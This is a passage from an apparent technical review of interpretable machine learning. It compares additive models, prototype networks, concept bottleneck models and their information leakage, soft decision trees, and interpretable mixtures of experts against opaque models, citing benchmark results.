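Later additive models recover some of that loss by adding surfaces for pairs of features, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a person can read as heat maps. *GAMI-Net* (2020) does this with neural networks. On 20 regression datasets with 500 to 20,640 rows, it predicted about as well as the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves and surfaces from many small decision trees. GAMI-Net tends to do better when the true curves are smooth, and the EBM when they change in steps.

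In November 2026, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues published a much larger test in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. They built an additive model from splines, which are flexible curves with adjustable points, and trained it like a neural network. They then compared it with published results for about 30 other methods on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. Without any tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 in regression and 7th of 32 in classification. Several of the other methods, such as ModernNCA and TabR, are newer than the opaque models in most earlier comparisons.

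The model that achieved this accuracy is harder to read because it includes every pair of features. On the FICO data, it would have 253 surfaces as well as the curves. The version without pairs was less accurate. A reader who can manage only ten plots would need a smaller model, and the TALENT ranking does not show how accurate that would be.

Additive models may have an advantage when conditions change. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed regions from regression datasets, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing regions. They compared their additive model with LightGBM, a leading opaque method, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. The additive model's R² fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison. The median advantage was 0.12 and the mean was 0.25, although two datasets on which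 LightGBM did extremely badly account for much of the mean. An ordinary accuracy test would not show this benefit because its training and test cases come from the same source.

### Large comparisons on tables

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven additive models with seven standard ones on 20 datasets, half for regression and half for classification. Five of the standard models were opaque (random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost, an ordinary neural network and TabNet, which uses attention to select features), and two were readable (decision trees and linear or logistic regression). The study searched extensively over settings, with 68,500 training runs in total, or roughly 245 per model and dataset. Insufficient tuning is therefore much less likely to explain why one group did worse than it is in Kadra and colleagues'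 test.

Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. The additive models they tested were competitive with the opaque ones, which shows that high accuracy does not require an opaque model. A readable model still may not match the best opaque model on every dataset. They first posted the comparison in September 2024, before the newest opaque methods appeared.

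The study scored interpretability on six properties, such as how few terms a model has and how smooth its curves are. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, object that these criteria rank decision trees low, although many people find trees easy to follow. They compare the size of readable models only within a family, rather than on a common scale. For example, they count the nodes of two kinds of decision tree.

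Billa and colleagues tested nine readable methods for regression and seven for classification on 216 datasets, 137 of them for regression. They allowed up to 50 tuning trials per setting, with a time limit, and ran every method on a single processor core. They included no opaque models, so the study cannot measure the trade-off directly, but it does show how much the result depends on which readable model a researcher picks.

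In regression, the choice of model mattered a great deal. The EBM ranked first, followed by a group made up of symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), IGANN (a neural additive model), and polynomial regression. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom, which supports Rudin's complaint that Breiman's simple models were needlessly weak.

In classification, the EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, was clearly worse, but the other methods' results overlapped. Billa and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from properties of a dataset such as its size and how linear it was, how well the readable methods would do on it. Its predictions had an R² of 0.64 for regression and 0.28 for classification. The methods may be hard to rank in classification partly because a classifier only has to put each case on the right side of a boundary, so two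 models can give different probabilities and the same answers. But the ranking stayed unclear when Billa and colleagues scored the probabilities themselves, so this cannot be the whole explanation. For classification, they advise practitioners to train several readable models and compare them.

Readability had a larger and more consistent effect on training time. The more expressive readable methods took 10 to 100 times as much computing as simple ones. An algorithm that optimises the whole decision tree took about 100 times as long as the usual split-by-split method, but its trees were much smaller and almost as accurate. IGANN was the slowest method in classification and among the slowest in regression, although a graphics processor would have sped it up.

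Unequal tuning can change which model appears more accurate, even when both are readable. IGANN's developers reported that it could outperform the EBM, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues found the EBM more accurate in many cases, and attributed the difference to a setting in the earlier study that prevented the EBM from using interactions between features.

The published literature is consistent with a small average gap. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows and more features, as the theory of estimation error predicts, though their advantage narrowed over time. When a paper reported several versions of a model,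 Doohan and colleagues used the best one. This favours whichever kind of model the original researchers worked on harder, and many papers gave too little detail about their networks to tell which kind that was.

### Linear explanations of images

A sum of one curve per pixel would fail on photographs, because a single pixel gives almost no information about whether a picture shows a dog. Networks that keep a sum over pixels therefore use weights that depend on the whole image.

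B-cos networks do this by changing the basic unit. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the results. A B-cos unit scales w to length 1 and computes

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · wᵀx

where cos(x, w) is 1 if the input points in the same direction as the weights and 0 if it is at right angles to them. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. With B = 2, an input of length 1 gives an output of 0.81 if the cosine is 0.9 and 0.09 if it is 0.3. An ordinary unit would give 0.9 and 0.3. Poorly aligned inputs thus count for much less, and the unit can produce a large output only if its weights resemble the input. Training therefore pushes the weights to align with patterns that matter for the task.

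For any one image, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single set of weights for the pixels:

f(x) = W(x)x

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced the design in 2022. They built it into several standard image networks and reported accuracy similar to that of the originals on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Displaying W(x) as a picture often makes the parts of the image that support the answer stand out. The picture shows exactly how the output for that image breaks down, but like the weights of a mesomorphic network, it does not give a rule that a person could apply to the next image.

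Kadra and colleagues took a simpler approach. They replaced the last layer of ResNet50, a widely used image network, with one that outputs a weight for every pixel and class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this version was 87.5% accurate, compared with 88.8% for an ordinary ResNet50 trained on the same schedule. Kadra and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant, but each figure is an average of only five runs, with a spread of about 1.5 points or more between runs. The results are compatible with no loss and with a loss of 3 points.

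### Prototypes that look alike to the network

A prototype network explains its answer by pointing to examples. To identify a bird, it goes through four steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid, with a list of numbers describing each patch.
2. The network compares every patch with a set of stored prototypes, which are patches from training photographs, and measures the distance d between the two lists of numbers.
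3. It turns the smallest distance for each prototype into a similarity score, such as log((d² + 1)/(d² + 0.0001)).
4. It adds up the scores, with a weight for each prototype and species, and picks the species with the highest total.

A squared distance of 0.1 gives a score of 2.4 and a squared distance of 2 gives 0.4. If a cardinal's crest and beak prototypes have those scores and both have a weight of 1, together they add 2.8 to the total for "cardinal". A person sees the matching patches side by side, with their scores.

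Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *This Looks Like That*, tested this design on cropped photographs of 200 bird species. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same image networks without prototypes. This loss is larger than the average in Kadra and colleagues' comparison on tabular data, but still modest for a task with 200 possible answers.

The explanation works only if the viewer sees the same resemblance that the network used, which is not guaranteed. The network compares lists of numbers produced by an opaque image network. Two patches can have almost the same numbers because of a green background or a blurred edge, while a person assumes the match is about the beak. The numbers for a patch also depend on pixels outside it, so the highlighted square may leave out what produced the match. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues,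 2021) showed that deliberate changes to an image, and even traces of JPEG compression, could distort the comparisons.

The side-by-side patches still show which stored example the network used and how much it added to the score, and removing a prototype changes the output. But they don't show why the patches matched. One way to find out is to change the colour, texture or shape of a patch and measure how the similarity score responds. If recolouring the beak barely changes the score but replacing the background does, the caption "this beak looks like that beak" is wrong. This test is itself a post-hoc explanation of the image network, so a prototype network is self-explaining only from the similarity scores onwards.

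### Raw signals from the heart

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes across a series of models, from one that uses the raw signal to one that is a readable formula. Their main dataset had more than a million ECGs from a hospital in Boston. They optimised each model separately but used the same split between training and test data for all of them.

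The readable models use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a typical heartbeat into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Here the list had 80 informative numbers. A cardiologist can vary one of them and see how the rebuilt heartbeat changes, for example in the height of a wave. The linear model is a weighted sum of these numbers. The last model, SCAN, can also draw how a typical heartbeat changes with age, sex or risk of death.

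| Model | Input | Average error in age (years) | Sex (AUC) | Death within five years (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque ResNet | 10-second recording | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Opaque ResNet | One typical heartbeat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Opaque ResNet | Rebuilt heartbeat | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Opaque small network | The 80 numbers | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model | The 80 numbers | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
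| SCAN | The 80 numbers | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The accuracy gap is much wider here than in most of the comparisons on tabular data. For predicting death, the linear model's AUC is 11 points lower than that of the best opaque model. Using a single heartbeat, which discards the rhythm, accounts for 3 of those points. Compressing the heartbeat into 80 numbers accounts for another 3, and the linear formula accounts for the remaining 5. For predicting age, the linear formula accounts for about two thirds of the added error.

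Some of this loss may be avoidable. The small opaque network does much better than the linear model with the same 80 numbers, so those numbers contain information that a linear formula cannot use. Patlatzoglou and colleagues attribute the gap to entanglement, where a single number mixes several influences on the heartbeat. They did not try an additive model with curves, which would be more flexible than the linear model and still readable. Adding terms for pairs of numbers would be harder to justify, since 80 numbers form 3,160 pairs. The team considers it safe to assume that complex representations will always conflict with clinical interpretation, but three prediction tasks and one kind of readable feature are weak evidence for such a general claim.

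Part of the opaque model's lead also depends on very fine detail that the autoencoder removes. A ResNet trained on original heartbeats did about 9% worse on rebuilt ones, while one trained on rebuilt heartbeats did equally well on both. The removed detail may include real signs of disease. It also includes electrical noise from muscles and spikes from pacemakers, which could help predict death in one hospital's records but be less useful elsewhere.

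## What is lost when a prediction must pass through named concepts?

In the heart study, training produced 80 numbers, and cardiologists then had to work out what each one meant. The designers of a concept bottleneck model instead name the concepts in advance, and training ties one unit of the network to each. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way to convert an ordinary network into one, by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and training those units on examples that people have labelled.

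The model computes its answer in two steps:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The concept predictor g turns an input x, such as a knee X-ray, into k concept values, such as scores for bone spurs and joint narrowing. The label predictor f turns those values into an answer, such as arthritis severity. Because f receives nothing else, the X-ray can affect the answer only through the k values.

Training involves two losses. The concept loss L_C measures how far the concept values are from the labels that people gave, and the label loss L_Y measures how far the final answers are from the truth. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

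- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, f to the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adjust to g's usual mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C.

Joint training minimizes the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, which measures how poorly the units match their named concepts. With λ = 0.01, a change that lowers the label loss by 0.02 reduces the total loss even if it raises the concept loss by 1. With λ = 0, training no longer ties the units to their named concepts, and the model is an ordinary network.

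### Results on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 concepts and knee grades from 0 to 3. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour.

| Model | Knee grade (root-mean-square error) | Bird species (error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
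| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network, also trained to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

For knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Radiologists use the same ten concepts when they grade an X-ray, so the concepts cover nearly everything the grade depends on. The sequential model also needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

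On the birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and the other two bottleneck models' rates were 6.5 and 6.8 points higher. The last row gives a stricter comparison, with a network that also had the concept labels as extra training data but had no bottleneck. Its error rate was 16.2%, which is 3.7 points lower than the joint model's.

A concept bottleneck can be more accurate than an ordinary network when conditions change after training. Koh and colleagues pasted photographed birds onto new backgrounds, matched each species to one kind of place in training, and reshuffled the places for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Many species with the same wing colour had different backgrounds in training, so the background was a poor clue to wing colour.

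### Correcting a concept by hand

If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that concept's value and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification also became substantially more accurate, but this required correcting several groups of concepts. The bird results overstate the benefit, because the team had used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept labels.

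Design choices that make a model more accurate after its concepts are corrected can make it less accurate before correction. When all ten knee concepts were set to their true values, the independent model did best because its label predictor had learned from true values. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the others. In the joint model for birds, passing probabilities rather than raw scores to the label predictor made corrections work better but raised the error rate before correction from 19.9% to 22.4%.

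Koh and colleagues trained one knee model jointly with λ = 0.01, and its concept values did not match their names well. Its label predictor relied on information in those values other than the named concepts, so its predictions got slightly worse when the true concept values replaced them.

### When two classes share every concept

Suppose a list of animal concepts contains only "fur" and "tail", and a test set has 40 cats, 40 dogs and 20 frogs. Cats and dogs have both fur and a tail, while frogs have neither. If f receives only the true answers, it has to give all the cats and dogs the same label, so it can classify at most 40 + 20 = 60 animals correctly. In general, the highest possible accuracy is

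Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y | c)

where c runs over the combinations of concept values and y over the classes. More data or a larger network cannot raise this limit. Adding the concept "retractable claws" raises it to 100%.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), measure how complete a list is with a ratio:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

Completeness is the information that the concepts C carry about the label Y, divided by the information that C and the input X carry about Y together. In the animal example, the concepts carry 0.72 bits. If a photograph always reveals the species, the total is 1.52 bits and the completeness is 47%. A completeness of 1 means the input adds no information about the label once the concepts are known, the condition Barbiero and colleagues set for ruling out side channels.

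Lists of concepts are often incomplete because nobody can foresee every concept a task needs. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, do not show whether a cancer has spread, but the choice of treatment depends on it. When the team removed a large share of the concepts from the bird data, the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true values of the rest fell from 100% to 83.6%. On skin-lesion data, it fell from 99.9% to 84.0%.

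### How leakage restores accuracy

Most concept bottlenecks pass on soft values, such as a 93% probability of fur, rather than a plain yes or no. Havasi and colleagues use cats and dogs to show how these values can carry extra information. Suppose the concept predictor g gives every cat 0.95 for fur and 0.93 for tail, and every dog 0.93 for fur and 0.95 for tail. The classifier f can then label every animal correctly by comparing the two values. The concepts are still accurate in the ordinary sense, since cats and dogs do have fur and tails. But a person who reads "fur, tail" beside the answer "cat" has not learned why the model gave that answer. If someone sets both values to 1, the difference between them disappears and the model can no longer distinguish cats from dogs.

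Joint training encourages such codes because they lower the label loss. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage also occurs without joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a concept predictor for "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer was always no, so the concepts could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. But a second network, trained afterwards on the predictor's two output probabilities, told odd from even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Each probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so even small values carry information about the digit's shape.

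In another experiment, the task was to say whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true. With one concept missing, the other two determine the answer only when they agree, which happens half the time, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. A network given the actual values of those two concepts reached exactly that. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts exceeded 90%. Each of its two units also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75, even though the concepts were unrelated in the data.

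Mahinpei and colleagues then tried meaningless concepts, each of which recorded only which side of a random plane an image fell on. With 100 of these concepts, a bottleneck model classified digits as odd or even with 92.4% accuracy using soft values and 78.3% using yes-or-no values. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model's concepts are relevant to its task.

### Hard concepts

A hard bottleneck trains f on true yes-or-no values, so f never has a chance to learn a code. For each new image, Havasi and colleagues draw 200 sets of yes-or-no answers according to g's probabilities and average the resulting predictions. They also built a version that predicts the concepts in sequence, taking earlier answers into account, so that it can avoid impossible combinations such as fur and scales. These are their results for birds:

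| Model | Species correct | All 112 concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard, concepts in sequence | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The soft model with λ = 0.01 classified 82.1% of birds correctly by species but almost never predicted all of a bird's concepts correctly. Koh and colleagues used the same λ for their joint bird model. Its average concept error of 3.1% was the lowest of their three bottlenecks but still meant about 3.5 wrong concepts per bird.

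The sequential hard model came within 1 point of the most accurate soft model, so a bottleneck with a complete list of concepts can be accurate without leakage. The hard model took about five times as long to train as the soft models, and its label predictor had an extra layer, which may explain part of its accuracy. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so getting all 112 right amounts to identifying the species. That may be why the model's two scores are almost equal, and it leaves open whether the model detected each feature in the photograph or recognised the species and inferred the concepts from it.

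### How researchers measure leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing a predicted concept ĉᵢ with its true value cᵢ:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; Y) − I(cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the label. If the true value of the concept "fur" removes 20% of that uncertainty and the model's predicted value removes 30%, the leakage is 0.10. A second score measures how much more information the predicted concepts contain about one another than the true ones do.

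Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in leakage. On one artificial dataset, Parisini and colleagues compared a model that passed concept probabilities to its label predictor with one that passed raw scores. Both got about 99% of concepts and 99% of labels right. When given the true concepts, the model that used probabilities did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the one that used raw scores did 30 points worse. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

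Leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when the team removed concepts, and in 7 of 9 when the label predictor f was a weighted sum but the task needed something more complicated. Making f easier to read may therefore make the concept values harder to trust, because g performs the computation that f can't. Raising λ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

These scores are estimates. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it. A score of zero also doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. The 100 random concepts would leak nothing by Parisini and colleagues' definition if the model passed on their true values.

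### Side channels

If the list of concepts is incomplete, a designer can add unnamed units and let f use them too. Havasi and colleagues added as many as 100 hidden yes-or-no values. During training, f received the true concepts along with the hidden values, so training did not reward storing missing information in the named concepts. When the team trained on only some of the concepts, the hidden values closed the accuracy gap between the hard model and the leaky soft model.

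A side channel leaves part of the prediction unexplained. Eight yes-or-no values are enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code, so a channel with 100 of them could in principle bypass the concepts. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel might duplicate a named concept, which would weaken any correction to it. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections still worked. On hospital records, they were as effective as in a model with the full list of concepts, and on birds they were weaker only after the first one or two groups of concepts had been corrected.

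This design also lets researchers measure how much the side channel's hidden values add to accuracy beyond the named concepts. They use a small extra network to predict the hidden values from the concepts alone, then measure how much accuracy drops when f uses these predictions in place of the real values.

Simply adding an unnamed unit to a soft, jointly trained model works less well. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with three concepts, two had named units, and the extra unit did not reliably learn the third. The named units still predicted the third concept with an AUC of nearly 0.7, where 0.5 would mean no leakage.

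### A vector for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept more room. The network computes two vectors, or lists of numbers, from the image. One represents the concept as present (c⁺) and the other as absent (c⁻). It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on a mixture:

ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

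If the model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.1 and a person corrects it to 1, f receives only c⁺. The model learns to respond to such corrections because they are made at random during training.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that their models match or exceed the accuracy of ordinary networks and gain more from corrections than plain bottlenecks do. One of their tests sorted photographs of celebrities into 256 classes using only six yes-or-no concepts. Six such concepts allow 64 combinations, so a hard bottleneck could distinguish at most 64 classes.

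The extra information has to come from the vectors. The concept loss constrains p, but c⁺ and c⁻ can carry almost anything about the image. Parisini and colleagues note that in the original work, removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged. In their own tests, accuracy rose with the amount of label information in the vectors and had no clear relation to how well the model predicted the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise suggests that these models may be less interpretable than plain bottlenecks.

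Even when corrections improve predictions in this design, the improvement may be misleading. Correcting a concept selects the vector that matches its true value, and training with corrections can lead the network to store more information about the label in that vector. Correcting "black wings" would then improve the prediction partly because the selected vector contains more information about the species. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on the bird dataset and one artificial dataset, but not on three others.

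### Post-hoc bottlenecks and concepts from language models

The designs above need people to label concepts in thousands of images. A post-hoc bottleneck avoids most of that work by starting from a trained network. For each concept, it finds a direction in the network's internal numbers and measures how far an image lies along it. It then predicts the image's class from those measurements. Despite the name "post-hoc", this is a self-explaining model, because changing a measurement changes the output.

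A language model can also supply the list of concepts. For a cardinal, it might suggest "red crest" and "short thick beak". A vision-language model such as CLIP, which places images and phrases in a common space, then scores how well each phrase matches an image. This removes almost all of the labelling work, but nobody has checked the scores against true concept labels.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, notes that both kinds of model still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks in their developers' own evaluations. Designers can recover accuracy by adding a residual, as in Barbiero and colleagues' small language models, but then the concept weights no longer explain the whole answer.

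Leakage is a particular risk when the list of concepts is long. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers a network that describes each image with d numbers, from which a linear formula can separate the classes. With high probability, the classes stay separable when the bottleneck uses a number of random concepts on the order of d. For example, if d = 512, then 512 random weighted sums are normally enough to reconstruct all the original numbers. A bottleneck with hundreds of phrases could therefore be accurate even if the phrases had nothing to do with the task. The paper proposes a tree of m smaller bottlenecks, each with its own concepts, which multiplies the number of random concepts needed by m.

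*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young". In November 2026, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* described two tests for this kind of leakage. One shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model, so any accuracy above chance must come from information other than the concepts. The other supplies the correct concepts and checks whether accuracy falls. A model with machine-scored concepts leaked strongly, while the paper's own design, which models how concepts occur together, showed no sign of leakage. For the machine-scored model, the second test replaced each score with an average. This also removes legitimate detail, such as how red a crest is, which may explain some of any fall in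 accuracy.

### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on concept embeddings, argues that some leakage is benign. Most real concept lists are incomplete, so a model that uses only the named concepts will often be too inaccurate to be useful. It also cannot fully explain the right answer, which depends on something missing from the list. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept leakage if the model still responds well to corrections, and proposes training it to predict accurately when every concept has its true value.

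This standard is reasonable for a doctor who mainly wants to correct the model's mistakes, but it is weaker for judging explanations. A hard bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts makes more errors, but those concepts still account for its answers. A leaky model with the same list can base an answer on something else. Training on corrected concepts may not prevent this, since Parisini and colleagues found that a model can respond well to corrections by storing hints in the vectors that the corrections select.

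### How much of the prediction avoided the concepts?

Suppose hybrids A and B both identify 90% of birds correctly, but without their side channels A identifies 87% and B 30%. The concepts alone are enough for nearly all of A's accuracy but only a third of B's, a difference that wouldn't appear in a table listing 90% for both. The comparison is fairest when the concept part was trained on its own. If it was trained together with the side channel, switching the channel off may make the concepts look less useful than they could be, because the concept part was never trained to predict without it.

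A leakage score cannot replace this test. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for a plain bottleneck, 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.108 for a probabilistic design, from a single training run of each. An energy-based design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't have to carry extra information about the label. Judged by leakage alone, it would look like the most trustworthy of the four.

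## Can an opaque classifier be divided among readable experts?

A designer who already has an accurate opaque model can use distillation to turn it into a readable one. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, tried this with a single tree. An ordinary decision tree asks about one feature at a time, and each answer determines the next question. At every branching point, or node, a soft tree weighs all the features together and computes a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

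p(x) = σ(w · x + b)

Each node has its own weights w, called a filter, and its own constant b. Because p changes smoothly with w and b, training can adjust the whole tree at once. Each leaf at the bottom holds a fixed list of probabilities for the possible answers, and the tree outputs the list at the leaf the input is most likely to reach.

On handwritten digits, a tree with eight levels of nodes was 94.45% accurate when trained on the true labels alone and 96.76% accurate when also trained on the outputs of a neural network, a method called distillation. The network was 99.21% accurate, so distillation closed about half the gap, but the tree still made about four times as many errors as the network. On capital letters described by simple measurements, distillation raised a nine-level tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the group of networks it copied scored 95.9%.

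A single tree loses accuracy partly because its branches don't share learned features. A network can use the same feature, such as a loop, for every digit, but each branch of a tree has to learn its own features from the examples that reach it, and each split leaves fewer. If 60,000 training images are spread evenly over 256 leaves, each leaf gets about 234.

The tree is also harder to read than its shape suggests. The explanation for one digit consists of eight filters with 784 weights each. Frosst and Hinton display the filters as pictures, and some are clear. One node separates 3s from 8s by checking the two areas where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. However, *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) finds that a soft tree with over 400 parameters offers little or no interpretability in a bridge-maintenance task, although it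 scores about 90%, compared with 57% for an ordinary tree. Ji and colleagues consider the routing function the core difficulty in designing readable neural trees. Some later trees route by cut points on single features or by similarity to stored prototypes. Others put attention layers between the nodes, which lets the tree represent more but makes each decision harder to follow.

### Twenty formulas and a router

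Several simple models can approximate a complicated function more closely than one can, if each handles only part of the input space. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) proves that enough linear experts can approximate any continuous function. But as with models that give one answer per fixed cell, the number needed rises steeply with the number of input variables. For a smooth function of 30 variables, with the input space divided into regions of equal size, halving the guaranteed error takes 32,768 times as many experts. A mixture that people can read must use far fewer experts, so its accuracy depends heavily on how well the router divides the input space.

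*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) tested a readable and an opaque router on the same task, predicting sales at Rossmann stores from 30 features. The readable router scores each of 20 experts with a weighted sum of the features and the experts' recent errors. The opaque router is a neural network. With either router, only the expert with the highest score makes the prediction. Training rewards accuracy, discourages the router from neglecting any expert, and pushes the experts to differ from one another.

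| Model | Router | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| One linear formula | None | 1,499 |
| One soft tree | None | 1,181 |
| 20 linear formulas | Readable | 1,299 |
| 20 soft trees | Readable | 821 |
| 20 linear formulas | Opaque | 671 |
| 20 soft trees | Opaque | 548 |
| Ordinary neural network | None | 458 |

Using 20 linear formulas closes 19% of the gap between one formula and the neural network when the router is readable, and 79% when it is opaque. The experts are linear formulas in both versions, so most of the improvement depends on an opaque router.

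The readable router cost nothing when Ismail and colleagues forecast series such as electricity use and climate measurements. On several of those series, a single linear formula already beat the neural networks, so the router had little to add. In one example with two experts, the forecasts are

y₁ = −0.049a − 0.29b + 1.17c
y₂ = −0.081a − 0.23b + 1.13c

where a, b and c are the three latest readings, starting with the most recent. If all three are 1, the experts predict 0.831 and 0.819. A person can read the whole model, but could almost replace it with one formula.

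On data from the FICO contest, the fully readable version had an error of 3.37, against 3.32 for a neural network. On three classification datasets, the readable version's AUC was either higher than the best opaque model's or within 0.001 of it. Ismail and colleagues took the other models' scores from earlier publications, so these comparisons are less controlled than the one on store sales.

They also asked 15 people to predict whether a sales forecast would rise, fall or stay the same after a change to the inputs. The participants were right 69% of the time with the mixture's explanations and 42% with SHAP explanations of a neural network. The mixture in this study had the readable router, so the study does not show that people understand the more accurate version with an opaque router. Even with soft trees as experts, the readable-router version's sales error was about 80% higher than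 the neural network's.

Ismail and colleagues also built a hybrid in which one of the experts is a neural network. The hybrid's error was 452, slightly below the 458 of a neural network alone. It sent 43% of cases to readable soft trees, but the rest of its predictions remained opaque.

### Route, interpret, repeat

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, aimed for a coverage of at least 90% on images. They start with a trained image network and freeze its early layers. A separate component uses the output of those layers to predict named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, as in a post-hoc bottleneck. The team keeps only concepts that this component predicts with a score of at least 70% on held-out images. The procedure, which they call "route, interpret, repeat", then has four steps:

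1. A selector takes an image's concept values c and computes a number π(c) between 0 and 1. If the number is at least 0.5, the image goes to an expert.
2. The expert predicts the class from the concepts and expresses its reasons as a logical rule. It learns mainly from the opaque model's outputs and partly from the true labels.
3. All other images go to a residual network. It keeps the frozen layers and retrains the last few to reproduce the part of the opaque model's output that the expert missed.
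4. The residual network takes the place of the opaque model, and the procedure repeats with a new selector and a new expert.

The team stops adding experts when the existing ones cover at least 90% of the images or the residual network's accuracy falls below 70%. Each bird classifier ended up with six experts.

The selector and the expert train together. In the first round, the main part of their loss is

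Σⱼ π(cⱼ)ℓⱼ / Σⱼ π(cⱼ) + λ · max(0, τ − coverage)²

Here ℓⱼ is the expert's loss on image j, coverage is the average of π(cⱼ) over all m training images, and τ is the target coverage. The fraction is the expert's average loss on the images it receives. In later rounds, the formula also multiplies each term in the numerator by the probability that the earlier selectors passed the image on. A further term trains the expert on all images, so that it learns useful features before it specialises.

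Suppose the expert has a loss of 0.1 on eight images and 2.0 on two harder ones, with τ = 0.9 and λ = 32, the value used for birds. If the selector sends it only the eight easy images, the average loss is 0.10, but missing the target by 0.1 adds 32 × 0.1² = 0.32, for a total of 0.42. Sending nine images gives 0.31, and sending all ten gives 0.48. The total is therefore lowest when the selector meets the target and leaves out one of the harder images, so training rewards it for keeping difficult images away from the readable expert.

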